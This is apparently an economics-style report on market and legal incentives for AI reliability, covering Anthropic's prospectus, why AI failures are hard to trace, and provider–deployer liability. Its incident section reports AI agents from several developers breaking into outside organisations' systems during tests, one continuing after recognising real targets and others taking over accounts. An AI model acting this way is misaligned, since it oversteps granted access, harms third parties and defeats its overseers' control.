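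Kaplan's reason and the commercial one are hard to tell apart because they lead to the same behaviour. A company will want to stay ahead of its rivals if it believes it is more careful than they are and wants to influence how they build AI, but also if it wants only profit and needs to keep its customers. Both kinds of company would accept a pause that applied to everyone, since neither would lose its position. Fortune (2026) reported that in June Anthropic supported a pause only if well-resourced developers in several countries stopped on the same terms. Either reason could explain that condition, so it doesn't show which is stronger.

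Steps a company takes alone and at its own expense are more informative. In September, without waiting for its rivals, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. But it released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei called for a slower pace.

Anthropic's dispute with the US government is stronger evidence of conviction. In February, the same month it removed the promise to pause, Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the defence department designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August a district court largely sided with Anthropic, but in September an appeals court upheld the designation, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include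 human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

In this case the customer wanted fewer restrictions and the government pressed Anthropic to remove them, so neither customer demand nor government pressure can explain why Anthropic refused. Its leaders' beliefs could explain it, as could its need to keep employees who share those beliefs. The dispute is only partly about reliability, because a company might object to mass surveillance even if its models did the work perfectly.

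### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus, which it made public on 26 October before selling shares, describes more fully how the company thinks safety affects its business. Shareholders may sue a company if a risk it left out later costs them money, so companies have a reason to list everything that could go wrong. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* notes that Anthropic's risks fill more than 90 pages, compared with 38 in SpaceX's filing. Investors can't tell from the length how likely any of those risks is.

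Anthropic presents reliability as good for sales. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) describes a draft in which the company called reliable, trustworthy and secure AI a collective responsibility and predicted that "the market will reward it". Any company selling shares would like investors to believe this. The draft's less flattering statements are more informative because Anthropic had no commercial reason to invent them. It said that the returns on its safety spending were unclear and that safety competed with computing power and staff for limited funds. It also said that new models drive customers' usage, and therefore revenue, and that staying at the frontier involves frequent, overlapping releases.

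Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of what a late release might cost. Its quarterly revenue rose by about $5.2 billion in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion. If all of that growth depended on new models, and a delay pushed it back by a month, the company would lose about $1.7 billion of revenue in a quarter. This estimate is probably too high, because existing models also win new customers.

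Losing one very large customer could cost as much. Two businesses provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. If they spend similar amounts, each was worth about $1.7 billion in the third quarter. Anthropic would have good reason to delay a model by a month if it expected the model's faults to drive one of them away for a quarter. If it thought the chance was only one in ten, the expected loss would be $170 million and the delay would look much too expensive.

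Other figures suggest that Anthropic's customers have rarely left so far, but these figures are hard to interpret. The number of customers that had spent at least $100,000 over the previous year rose from about 950 to 11,900 in the year to September 2026. Kahawatungu also gives a net revenue retention of roughly 900%, which means that total spending by customers from a year earlier had grown to nine times its previous level, even after accounting for those who left. But if customers who made up a fifth of the earlier spending had left, the rest could have produced the same figure by spending about eleven times as much as before. When demand grows this fast, a developer can lose dissatisfied customers without any visible effect on its revenue.

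Anthropic also warned that it might not discover some of a model's capabilities until after release, and might then have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense". That expense gives it a reason to test thoroughly beforehand, much as the cost of a recall does for a carmaker. A software company can usually replace a faulty model faster than a carmaker can repair recalled cars, but customers who have built applications around the model would have to redo some of their work.

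The prospectus also gives an internal reason for reliability. Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. The company warned that misbehaving models could undermine this work and introduce weaknesses into its systems or the training of later models. Such flaws could be "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

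When an agent spoils Anthropic's own work, Anthropic bears the loss even if no customer complains and no court awards damages. This makes it the kind of buyer that should choose reliability once the losses are large enough. But the incentive covers only faults that affect the company's own work, and Anthropic might fix those without preventing its models from harming other people.

Anthropic's reliance on its own models also gives it a reason to hurry. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's business plan centers on having AI systems build their own successors, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Anthropic also made clear that it wouldn't slow frontier AI development alone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril* notes that Anthropic argues it needs more powerful AI to make AI safe. A developer that believes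 this can care about safety and still refuse to give up capability.

Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any company's frontier model could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation. This shared risk gives developers a common interest in reliability, but gives each of them only a weak reason to act on it.

Shareholders who dislike these choices can do little to change them. The seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a single special share, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, and a separate trust elects most of the board. Investors can still sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money or pay its staff in shares, but they can't outvote the founders on when to release a model. If Anthropic holds back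 a finished model for months while its rivals gain customers and its share price falls, the most likely reason will be the founders' convictions.

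## Why AI failures are hard to trace to a firm

Customers, courts and investors can penalise a developer only for failures they know about and can connect to it. Air crashes usually meet both conditions, but AI failures often meet neither. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that firms have less reason to invest in safety when harms are "diffuse, delayed, or difficult to trace back to their source".

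### Where the trail breaks

Many failures go unpunished because nobody notices them. Suppose 10 million people consult a model before making a decision, and its advice raises the share who choose badly from 1% to 1.1%. The model causes 10,000 bad decisions, on top of the 100,000 that people would have made anyway. If someone investigates one of these 110,000 decisions, there is only about a 9% chance that the model caused it. A researcher could detect the harm by comparing users with similar people who didn't use the model, but couldn't tell which users it had hurt.

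Failures are also hard to trace when the harm appears long after the error. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores hardly changed. Someone who follows such advice may fall ill months later and never connect the illness to the chatbot.

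People who do notice an error may be unable to reproduce it, because a language model can respond differently to the same request. If a model makes a mistake in one run out of 100, an investigator who repeats the task 50 times has about a 40% chance of seeing it. The provider may also have changed or retired the model in the meantime. Even when the mistake can be reproduced, researchers often can't trace how the input led to the output, whereas engineers can often find the crack that made a metal part fail.

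A complete record of the original run would help trace the failure, but each firm involved may hold only part of it. The model provider has the model's inputs and outputs, the deployer knows what its software did with them, and the maker of a connected tool has the requests the tool received. The customer may have only the result. Any of these firms may have deleted its part or may refuse to share it.

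Even when full records exist, several parties may have contributed to a failure. Suppose a travel agency's assistant books a flight for the wrong day. The model misread an ambiguous date, the agency hadn't specified which date format its customers use, the booking tool accepted a return flight that left before the outbound one, and the customer confirmed without reading the details. The model's developer, the agency, the tool's provider and the customer could each have prevented the mistake, so each can truthfully blame the others.

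### The margin a firm needs when blame is uncertain

If customers can't always trace a failure, a firm needs a higher margin to make reliability pay, just as it did when Shapiro's buyers discovered quality only in some years. Let θ be the probability that, in any year, customers trace a careless firm's failures to it and leave. The firm then keeps quality up only if

p − c_H ≥ r(c_H − c_L)/θ,

where p is the price, c_H and c_L are the costs of supplying a reliable and an unreliable product, and r is the yearly discount rate. With a discount rate of 10% and a cost difference of 2, the firm needs a margin of 0.2 if customers always trace its failures, and a margin of 2 if they do so one year in ten.

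Better tracing lowers the required margin most when failures are rarely traced. Raising θ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the margin by 1, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the margin by less than 0.07.

Because the trail can break in several places, θ is a product. Let n be the probability that someone notices the failure, e the probability that enough evidence survives, and a the probability that people then blame the right firm. Then

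θ = n × e × a.

If n is 0.4 and both e and a are 0.5, θ is only 0.1, even though no single step is hopeless.

### How long attribution took in 2026

Between April and July 2026, AI agents from several developers got into outside organisations' computer systems without permission during tests or training. These incidents should have been easier to trace than an ordinary wrong answer, because an intrusion can leave records on the victim's computers as well as the developer's. The public still waited months to learn who was responsible for most of them.

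| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public learned whose model it was | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July | 10 days |
| OpenAI agent at Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 23 September | 97 days |
| Anthropic's models in security tests | From April | 24 July | 30 July | 91–120 days for the earliest |
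| Google's Gemini in security tests | May | July | 18 September | 110–140 days |

The Hugging Face break-in became public quickly because the victim noticed it. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers four days later. But two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not detected the activity, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" if his company hadn't reported it.

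The dates suggest that most of the other discoveries happened because one victim, Hugging Face, noticed it had been attacked. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure, and found its three incidents the next day. On 27 July it told the victims and Irregular, the contractor that had built the tests. Irregular informed Google at the end of July. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review it had also begun because of the Hugging Face attack. If Hugging Face had missed the attack, the public might not have learned of any of these incidents. The table leaves out failures that nobody has traced, so the delays it shows are probably shorter than is typical.

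In the Medicare breach, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public files on a government website, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. OpenAI took 55 days to record the incident internally and another 29 to tell the Australian government. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first.

The government then took 13 days to tell the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI wrote to an inbox for public tip-offs, where staff found the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the fault on 15 September and rated its impact as low. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September. In the meantime, the agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Victims, like firms, can have a reason to keep quiet. They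 may want time to repair their systems, or they may find the breach embarrassing.

Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI for its delay but also promised to investigate why government systems missed the breach.

A delay of a few months only slightly weakens a firm's incentive if the failure always becomes known eventually. Under the earlier formula for slow detection, a firm whose failures were always discovered after 97 days would need a margin of only 0.05, compared with 0.2 if they were discovered after a year. Failures that are never discovered weaken the incentive much more. Delay may still matter more for AI than the formula implies, because developers replace their models so often that a customer who learns in September what a model did in May may already be using its successor.

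### Who blamed whom

The incidents during security tests had the same cause. Developers test their models' hacking skills on simulated networks run by Irregular. These networks were connected to the internet, but the developers believed they were not.

Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 also broke into an outside service during tests by the contractor Irregular. Meta attributed this to "a misconfiguration by Irregular", according to Griffin and Metz's *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*. OpenAI and Anthropic each described a misunderstanding with Irregular. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that Anthropic also promised to approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentioned only a misconfiguration inside a third party's test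 environment. Irregular said that the incidents involved neither an escape from a sealed environment nor sophisticated hacking.

Google denied that its incidents were misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test* reports that Google also saw no need to disclose them publicly, because Gemini had stopped before completing its actions. Google confirmed the incidents only after *The Wall Street Journal* reported them, according to The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*.

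Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, largely accepts that the problem was containment. In her view, a model that attacks what it takes to be a practice target is following the exercise's instructions, and the developers' mistake was how they managed a supplier.

The contractor's error explains only part of what happened. Google says Gemini held back on its own in all three of its cases, whereas Claude reportedly continued after recognising that it had reached real companies' systems. The UK AI Security Institute reported another incident in August, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test where testers had deliberately given it internet access. Such access lets a model reach outsiders, but what it does next depends partly on how its developer trained it.

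Blaming a contractor may not protect a developer's reputation. The headline of Moon (2026), *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*, mentions Meta but not Irregular. Investors also reacted no differently to car recalls when a supplier had made the faulty part. If customers think the same way, developers have a reason to check their contractors' work.

### Whether customers blame the brand

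Customers who know which company's system failed may still hold the company less responsible because a machine made the mistake. *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, 2021) tested this in eight experiments, comparing people's reactions to a brand after a harmful error by an algorithm and after the same kind of error by a person. Some experiments measured behaviour, such as donations to charity, as well as opinions.

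People responded less negatively to the brand when an algorithm had made the error than when a person had. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi argue that this is because people think an algorithm is less able than a person to intend and to act, so they hold it less responsible for the harm and resent the brand less.

The effect weakened when the algorithm had human features such as a name, used machine learning, performed a subjective task, or interacted with the customer. A modern chatbot often meets all four conditions, so the leniency found in the experiments may apply more to a pricing formula than to Claude or ChatGPT, which became popular only after the experiments.

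The result compares machine errors with human ones, which also limits what it implies for AI developers. A software buyer choosing between two models will compare one machine's errors with another's, so leniency towards machines in general need not help the less reliable model. But when a company is deciding whether to replace staff with an AI system, leniency makes it less damaging to choose a system that makes as many mistakes as the staff did.

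*When Algorithms Go Bad*, Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi's summary for marketers, advises companies to publicise any technological supervision of their algorithms, because consumers then react less negatively to errors. This gives firms a reason to supervise their systems, but consumers can't easily tell whether the supervision works. A firm could therefore reduce the blame it receives without reducing the number of errors.

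*Public perception and autonomous vehicle liability* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2025) later found the opposite of leniency in experiments about accidents that another driver had caused. Participants judged the maker of a self-driving car more liable than the maker of an ordinary car, even though neither car was at fault. The self-driving car drew their attention, and they more readily imagined how it might have avoided the collision. This isn't a direct test of Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi's result, because the machine hadn't made an error, but it suggests that novelty can increase blame as well as reduce it.

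People may also blame the company they can see. In 2019, users complained that the Apple Card gave women lower credit limits than men in similar or worse financial positions. Much of the anger fell on Apple, whose name was on the card, although its partner Goldman Sachs set the limits. Apple had an incentive to choose its partner carefully, but it was blamed for a fault that wasn't confirmed, since New York's financial regulator later found no unlawful discrimination.

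### Blame for the whole industry

People who can't tell which firm's product is unsafe may avoid every firm's product, as American shoppers did with raw spinach. This may be especially likely with AI. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) told participants about mistakes that either an algorithm or a person had made in a public agency. Participants more readily expected failures from another algorithm than from another person, because they saw algorithms as very similar to one another.

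They may be partly right. Bengio and colleagues note that many applications depend on the same few models, so one fault can appear in all of them, and that separately developed models may share weaknesses. But people can also blame a defect common to the models when the fault lies with a supplier the firms share. Constantin notes that for months the press had covered the security-test incidents as separate breakouts, when they were largely one problem at Irregular.

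Undeserved blame weakens a careful firm's incentive. Let w be the yearly probability that customers leave a firm because of a rival's failure, however careful the firm has been. This has the same effect as the yearly chance of losing customers to a rival's better model, so the condition for keeping quality up becomes

p − c_H ≥ (r + w)(c_H − c_L) / [θ(1 − w)].

The table gives the margin a firm needs with the same discount rate of 10% and cost difference of 2.

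| Yearly chance of losing customers over a rival's failure | Own failures always traced (θ = 1) | Traced half the time (θ = 0.5) | Traced one time in ten (θ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 0.4 | 0.9 | 4.4 |
| 30% | 1.1 | 2.3 | 11.4 |

Collective blame also encourages free riding, because each firm can rely on the others to protect the industry's reputation. Suppose an incident at any one of five developers would cost each of them $1 billion in lost sales. One developer could lower its own chance of an incident by 10 percentage points by spending $300 million on testing. This would save the industry $500 million on average, but the developer would save only $100 million, so it wouldn't pay for the tests. It would pay for them if customers traced the incident to the responsible firm and that firm bore the whole $5 billion loss.

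So far there is little sign that customers have punished AI developers as a group. The share of American businesses paying OpenAI and Anthropic rose in the two months when the break-ins became public. But Griffin and Metz quote an analyst, Mandeep Singh, who thought the incidents might draw companies towards open-weight models and expected established cloud providers to have an advantage over frontier developers. Customers who switch for these reasons avoid a type of supplier, however careful each one has been.

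A shared reputation can make rivals police one another. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear companies could see that an accident at one company might close the others' plants. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects every plant and shares its grades with the heads of the other companies.

The chemical industry started a voluntary programme, Responsible Care, after the Bhopal disaster of 1984, but did not at first inspect members or punish those that fell short. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that members reduced their pollution more slowly than other firms. Fear of collective blame is evidently not enough to make firms careful unless the industry can identify and punish careless members.

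### Raising the odds of tracing a failure

Firms and governments can raise θ by keeping better logs, requiring incident reports or setting up independent investigations. Each mainly improves a different step in the chain, so their effects multiply. The table applies hypothetical improvements to the earlier example, in which customers trace one failure in ten.

| Remedy | Noticed (n) | Evidence survives (e) | Right firm blamed (a) | θ | Margin needed |
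|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 2.0 |
| Logging | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.1 |
| Incident reporting | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| Independent investigation | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 1.1 |
| All three | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.3 |

Logging makes the other remedies possible, but it achieves little unless someone reads the logs, which can be a huge task. OpenAI could identify the Medicare breach in August only because it had kept records of its agents' runs since June. The week before it appeared at Australia's parliamentary inquiry, the company said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search around 50 petabytes of data with about 7,000 graphics processors, according to Information Age. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the search goes back to November 2025. By early October, OpenAI had told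 more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents.

Someone also has to act on the records. Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* reports that by 26 May an OpenAI team had noticed agents in testing reaching the internet. The Hugging Face break-in followed in July, and OpenAI later accepted that early signals like the one in May could have triggered a faster response.

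Developers could label their agents' internet traffic. An organisation that found an intruder could then tell from the logs whose agent it was, without waiting for the developer to search its own files. The developer's network would have to add the label, because an agent that had gone beyond its permissions might also remove a label it controlled.

In the Medicare case, the main obstacle was that victims missed the failure. Incident reporting can reveal such failures, but when it is voluntary, each company decides what counts. Google thought its incidents didn't need to be published. By mid-September, OpenAI was promising to publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. It had taken about 20 business days just to tell the Australian agency about the Medicare breach.

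Australia is considering mandatory reporting, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome it. Anthropic said it would already notify the authorities within days. The companies may want to appear cooperative, but they could also benefit from a common rule. If one firm reports its failures and its rivals don't, it looks less reliable than they do, even if it is more careful. When every firm has to report, buyers can compare them more fairly, although the firm with the best monitoring may still appear to have the most incidents.

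A duty to report also gives a company a reason to search less thoroughly for failures if reports damage its sales, because it can't report what it hasn't found. Governments could reduce this problem by requiring minimum monitoring and punishing a company more heavily when someone else finds a failure first. Several jurisdictions have introduced reporting rules since early 2025, but Bengio and colleagues consider them too recent to judge.

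Outside investigators have found incidents that OpenAI missed or hadn't fully described. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that the company's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site on 13 May, two months before the main attack. OpenAI had disclosed part of this activity, but researchers told Reuters that the probing went further, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. In another case involving the software repository RubyGems, OpenAI employees reportedly learned that their agents were responsible only after the Nightingale Collective, a safety group, traced the activity to them.

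These researchers could raise n as well as a because the agents had left traces on public websites. They would have had much less evidence if an agent had made a mistake inside a private company's accounts. METR published its own investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August, but as a nonprofit it can't force a developer to hand over records.

An official investigator with that power, like the safety board that examines American air crashes, could help most when several parties share the blame. In the Irregular cases, it could have compared the contractor's settings with the developers' instructions and each model's transcript, then published one account of what each party had contributed. Instead, customers had to work out what had happened from separate announcements made over seven weeks, mostly by companies describing their own mistakes.

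## How the cost of a failure is divided among provider, deployer and insurer

Even if customers blame only the deployer when an AI product fails, the provider can still have a financial reason to improve its model. A deployer that pays for failures should be willing to pay more for a model that fails less often, so the provider of a less reliable model can bear part of the loss through lower fees.

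### How fees can reward a provider for safety

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider that sells access to several competing deployers. Only the deployers pay for accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Safety here means avoiding harmful mistakes of this kind, so it overlaps heavily with reliability. The companies act in this order:

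1. The provider decides how much to spend on making the model safer.
2. Each deployer bargains with the provider over the fee for using it.
3. Each deployer decides how much further safety training to do itself.
4. The deployers compete for customers.

Tsoy measures safety work in training examples. If a deployer's version of the model has had the benefit of x examples, its cost per sale is

a + b/x^β,

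where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the size of the accident costs that training can remove, and β is how quickly training removes them. The provider's examples fit each deployer's task less well than the deployer's own, so n of them count as only n^ρ, with ρ between 0 and 1. But they help every deployer at once.

Suppose each of the deployer's own examples costs λ, and its profit falls by A for each unit added to its cost per sale. It then chooses x to minimise Ab/x^β + λ(x − n^ρ), which gives

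x = (βAb/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

A deployer aims for the same total contribution however much the provider contributes (n). It makes up the difference itself, and adds nothing if the provider has already reached that total.

Competition leads deployers to aim for more safety than would maximise their industry's profit. Suppose there are five deployers and the substitutability of their products, γ, is 0.5, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. For every 3.5 that one deployer gains by cutting its costs, its four rivals lose 2 between them, so the industry gains only 1.5. Each deployer ignores its rivals' losses, so with β = 1 it aims for √(3.5/1.5), or about 1.5, times the safety level that would maximise the industry's profit. That is still about 3% below the best level when consumers' gains from cheaper products are added to the industry's profit, and this measure leaves out any harm that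 accidents do to consumers.

The provider has a weaker incentive because it pays for its safety work before it bargains over fees, and then gets only part of what that work saves deployers. Suppose that five deployers each aim for a total of 10 examples, that every example costs 1, that ρ is 0.5, and that provider and deployer split the gains from each deal equally. If the provider collects 1.56 examples, they count as 1.25 for each deployer, while 6.25 examples count as 2.5. Collecting the extra 4.7 examples would cost the provider 4.7 and save the deployers 6.25 in total. The provider would recover only 3.1 of that saving through a flat fee, so it stops at 1.56.

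A per-token fee makes the outcome slightly worse. It raises the deployer's cost per sale and so reduces its sales, which means each dollar the provider collects costs the deployer about $1.17. The provider then gets a smaller share of the savings and gathers only 1.15 examples.

In this example the final product is equally safe in every case, because the deployers make up the difference. The provider's low investment wastes money, since five companies each pay for work that one could have done. But if deployers can't retrain the model, the provider's choice determines how safe the product is.

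Tsoy also considers a law that moves part of the deployers' existing liability to the provider. The provider raises its fees to match, and neither safety nor anyone's profit changes. This result assumes that the provider and deployer can agree on the deployer's safety work as well as the fee. If they can, it matters little which of them is held responsible for a failure, as long as one of them pays for it.

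Failures that nobody traces to either company are a bigger problem. If deployers paid for only an eighth of the harm that training could prevent, b would be an eighth as large. With β = 1, they would aim for about 35% of the safety level they would choose if they paid for all of that harm, and would have about 2.8 times as many preventable accidents.

The fee mechanism also requires deployers to know how safe a model is when they bargain, and Tsoy assumes they do. A deployer that learns this only after months of use can't offer a higher fee in advance unless it relies on the provider's reputation.

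For the choice between capability and reliability, Tsoy's most important assumption is that more safety training never makes the AI less useful. Tsoy's model can therefore explain why a provider would pay for reliability, but not why it would give up capability to get it. The model also leaves out catastrophes and assumes that AI doesn't give any one deployer enough of an advantage to drive the others out.

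University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn in which competition has the opposite effect. In the paper, firms race to build AI that matches people at most mental work, and a catastrophe hurts all of them, whichever firm causes it. As more firms join, each devotes a larger share of its resources to speed and a smaller share to safety. These firms compete for a prize that goes to whoever finishes first, whereas Tsoy's deployers lose sales to each other when their products are unsafe.

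### When a rule for deployers makes AI less safe

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) treats safety and performance as separate choices that companies make. The provider first sets a starting level of each. A deployer can then add to both before selling the product, and the two companies split the revenue in fixed proportions.

In the simplest example, a provider and a deployer share revenue equally. Each unit of safety or performance in the final product earns 1, and each company's cost is the square of what it adds. The provider does best by adding 0.25 units of safety, and the deployer adds another 0.25, so the product ends up with 0.5. They make the same choices for performance.

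Suppose a regulator requires deployers to sell products with at least 0.4 units of safety. The existing product already meets this requirement. But if the provider supplies no safety, the deployer has to add the whole 0.4. The provider does better this way because it saves its own safety costs and still gets half the revenue, and the final product becomes less safe.

Without the rule this wouldn't be profitable, because the deployer would still add only 0.25 and the provider would lose too much revenue. The table shows the results of several rules, where each company's gain is its share of the revenue from safety minus its costs.

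| Minimum safety level | Provider supplies | Final safety | Provider's gain | Deployer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Deployer 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Provider 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.185 | 0.213 |
| Provider 0.30, deployer 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Provider 0.50, deployer 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

In this example, a rule for deployers lowers safety only if it sets the minimum safety level between 0.375 and 0.5. Below that range, the provider would lose too much revenue by cutting its safety work. Above that range, the rule requires the deployer to exceed the safety level that existed before it.

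The last two rules leave both companies better off, even though each could have chosen the same safety level voluntarily. Each company pays the full cost of its own safety work but gets only half the revenue from it, so both do too little. Without a rule that binds both, they can't solve this by promising each other to do more, because the deployer would gain by breaking its promise once the provider had done its part.

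In this example, safety and performance don't affect each other's costs, so the provider cuts safety without adding performance. Laufer and colleagues prove that weak rules can also backfire when safety work makes performance somewhat more expensive. The provider then has a further reason to cut safety, because doing so makes performance cheaper. A rule meant to make products safer could therefore lead the provider to build a more capable but less safe model.

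The paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026, and Gizmodo covered it under the headline *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim* (Yildirim, 2026). The headline is broader than the result, because a weak rule for the provider alone never lowers safety in the paper's model.

Tsoy finds no such backfiring, mainly because the deployers behave differently. Tsoy's deployers make up any shortfall even without a rule, so a weak rule gives the provider nothing new to exploit. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, the deployer adds 0.25 whatever it receives, unless a rule makes it do more. Tsoy's provider also has to accept a lower fee if it leaves deployers with more work, while the provider in Laufer and colleagues' model keeps a fixed share of the revenue. Weak rules could still backfire when Laufer and colleagues let the companies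 bargain over that share after learning the rule.

Real deployers probably fall between the two. A large company that tests a model against its own standard and negotiates its own price is closer to Tsoy's deployer. A small one that pays the list price and adds the same filter to any model is closer to the deployer in the other paper. A regulator would need to know how deployers respond when a provider does less, but neither paper includes data on this.

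### What contracts leave with the deployer

Contracts let providers avoid most of the direct cost of a failure. In 2025, the standard business terms of both OpenAI and Anthropic limited each side's liability, with some exceptions, to about what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months. A deployer that spends $200,000 a year on a model and loses $5 million when the model fails could recover at most 4% of its loss from the provider. OpenAI's terms for individual users in the United States set the limit at $100 or the past year's payments, whichever was greater.

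Within about four months in late 2023, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all promised to defend business customers against claims that a model's output infringed copyright. Their standard terms make no similar promise about wrong answers. So providers will take on a risk when enough customers worry about it and rivals offer the same protection.

A provider's promise to cover losses from its model's failures could help buyers tell reliable models from unreliable ones. Suppose one provider's model fails once in 10,000 tasks and another's once in 1,000, and each failure costs the deployer $1,000. Covering these losses would cost the first provider an average of 10 cents per task and the second $1. If both sold this cover for 50 cents per task, the first would make a profit and the second would lose money.

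The deployer also influences how often the model fails. A deployer with full cover has less reason to check the model's work or keep it away from important decisions. Economists call this moral hazard. A provider that can't see how deployers use its model has good reason to limit its liability even if the model is very reliable.

Tsoy's result suggests that limits on a provider's liability needn't reduce safety, because deployers who bear the losses will pay less for a model that causes them. But this holds only if deployers know how often the model fails. Otherwise, the limits remove one of the few signs of quality a buyer could trust before using the model.

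### What deployers owe their customers

A contract between a provider and a deployer doesn't bind the deployer's customers. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot said he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow refunds after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

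Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. The airline suggested that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot had told him. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal rejected this argument and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. It also held that customers don't have to check one part of a company's website against another. Air Canada had to pay CA$650.88 in damages, or about CA$812 with interest and fees.

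The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it shows why a deployer can't expect to avoid liability by blaming its software. The penalty was very small, though. If 1,000 passengers had each lost CA$650 through the same mistake and only Moffatt had sued, the airline would have paid about CA$812 for CA$650,000 of harm.

When the same company builds the model and runs the product, there is no blame to divide between provider and deployer. *The coverage gap* describes a lawsuit against Google by Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota. Google's AI search summaries had falsely said that the state's attorney general was suing Wolf River. Wolf River says this cost it $25 million in sales in 2024, and it is asking for more than $110 million. As a bystander, it can't punish Google by taking its business elsewhere, so a lawsuit is its main way of recovering the loss.

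American websites have long had legal protection from claims over what their users post. AI companies may have less of this protection because their models help create the content, according to a Moody's Analytics report cited in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

### The EU's new rules on proof

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If a defective component caused the harm, the component's maker can be liable along with the manufacturer of the whole product. That maker could be the provider of a model inside a deployer's product.

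The directive also makes failures easier to prove. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the company doesn't disclose the evidence;
- the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm;
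- or the harm came from an obvious malfunction in normal use.

If the case is still too technically complex to prove, the claimant may only need to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

These rules address cases where only the companies hold the evidence. A firm that deletes its logs may now have to prove that its product wasn't defective, which gives it a reason to keep them. The rules don't help people who never notice that AI has harmed them.

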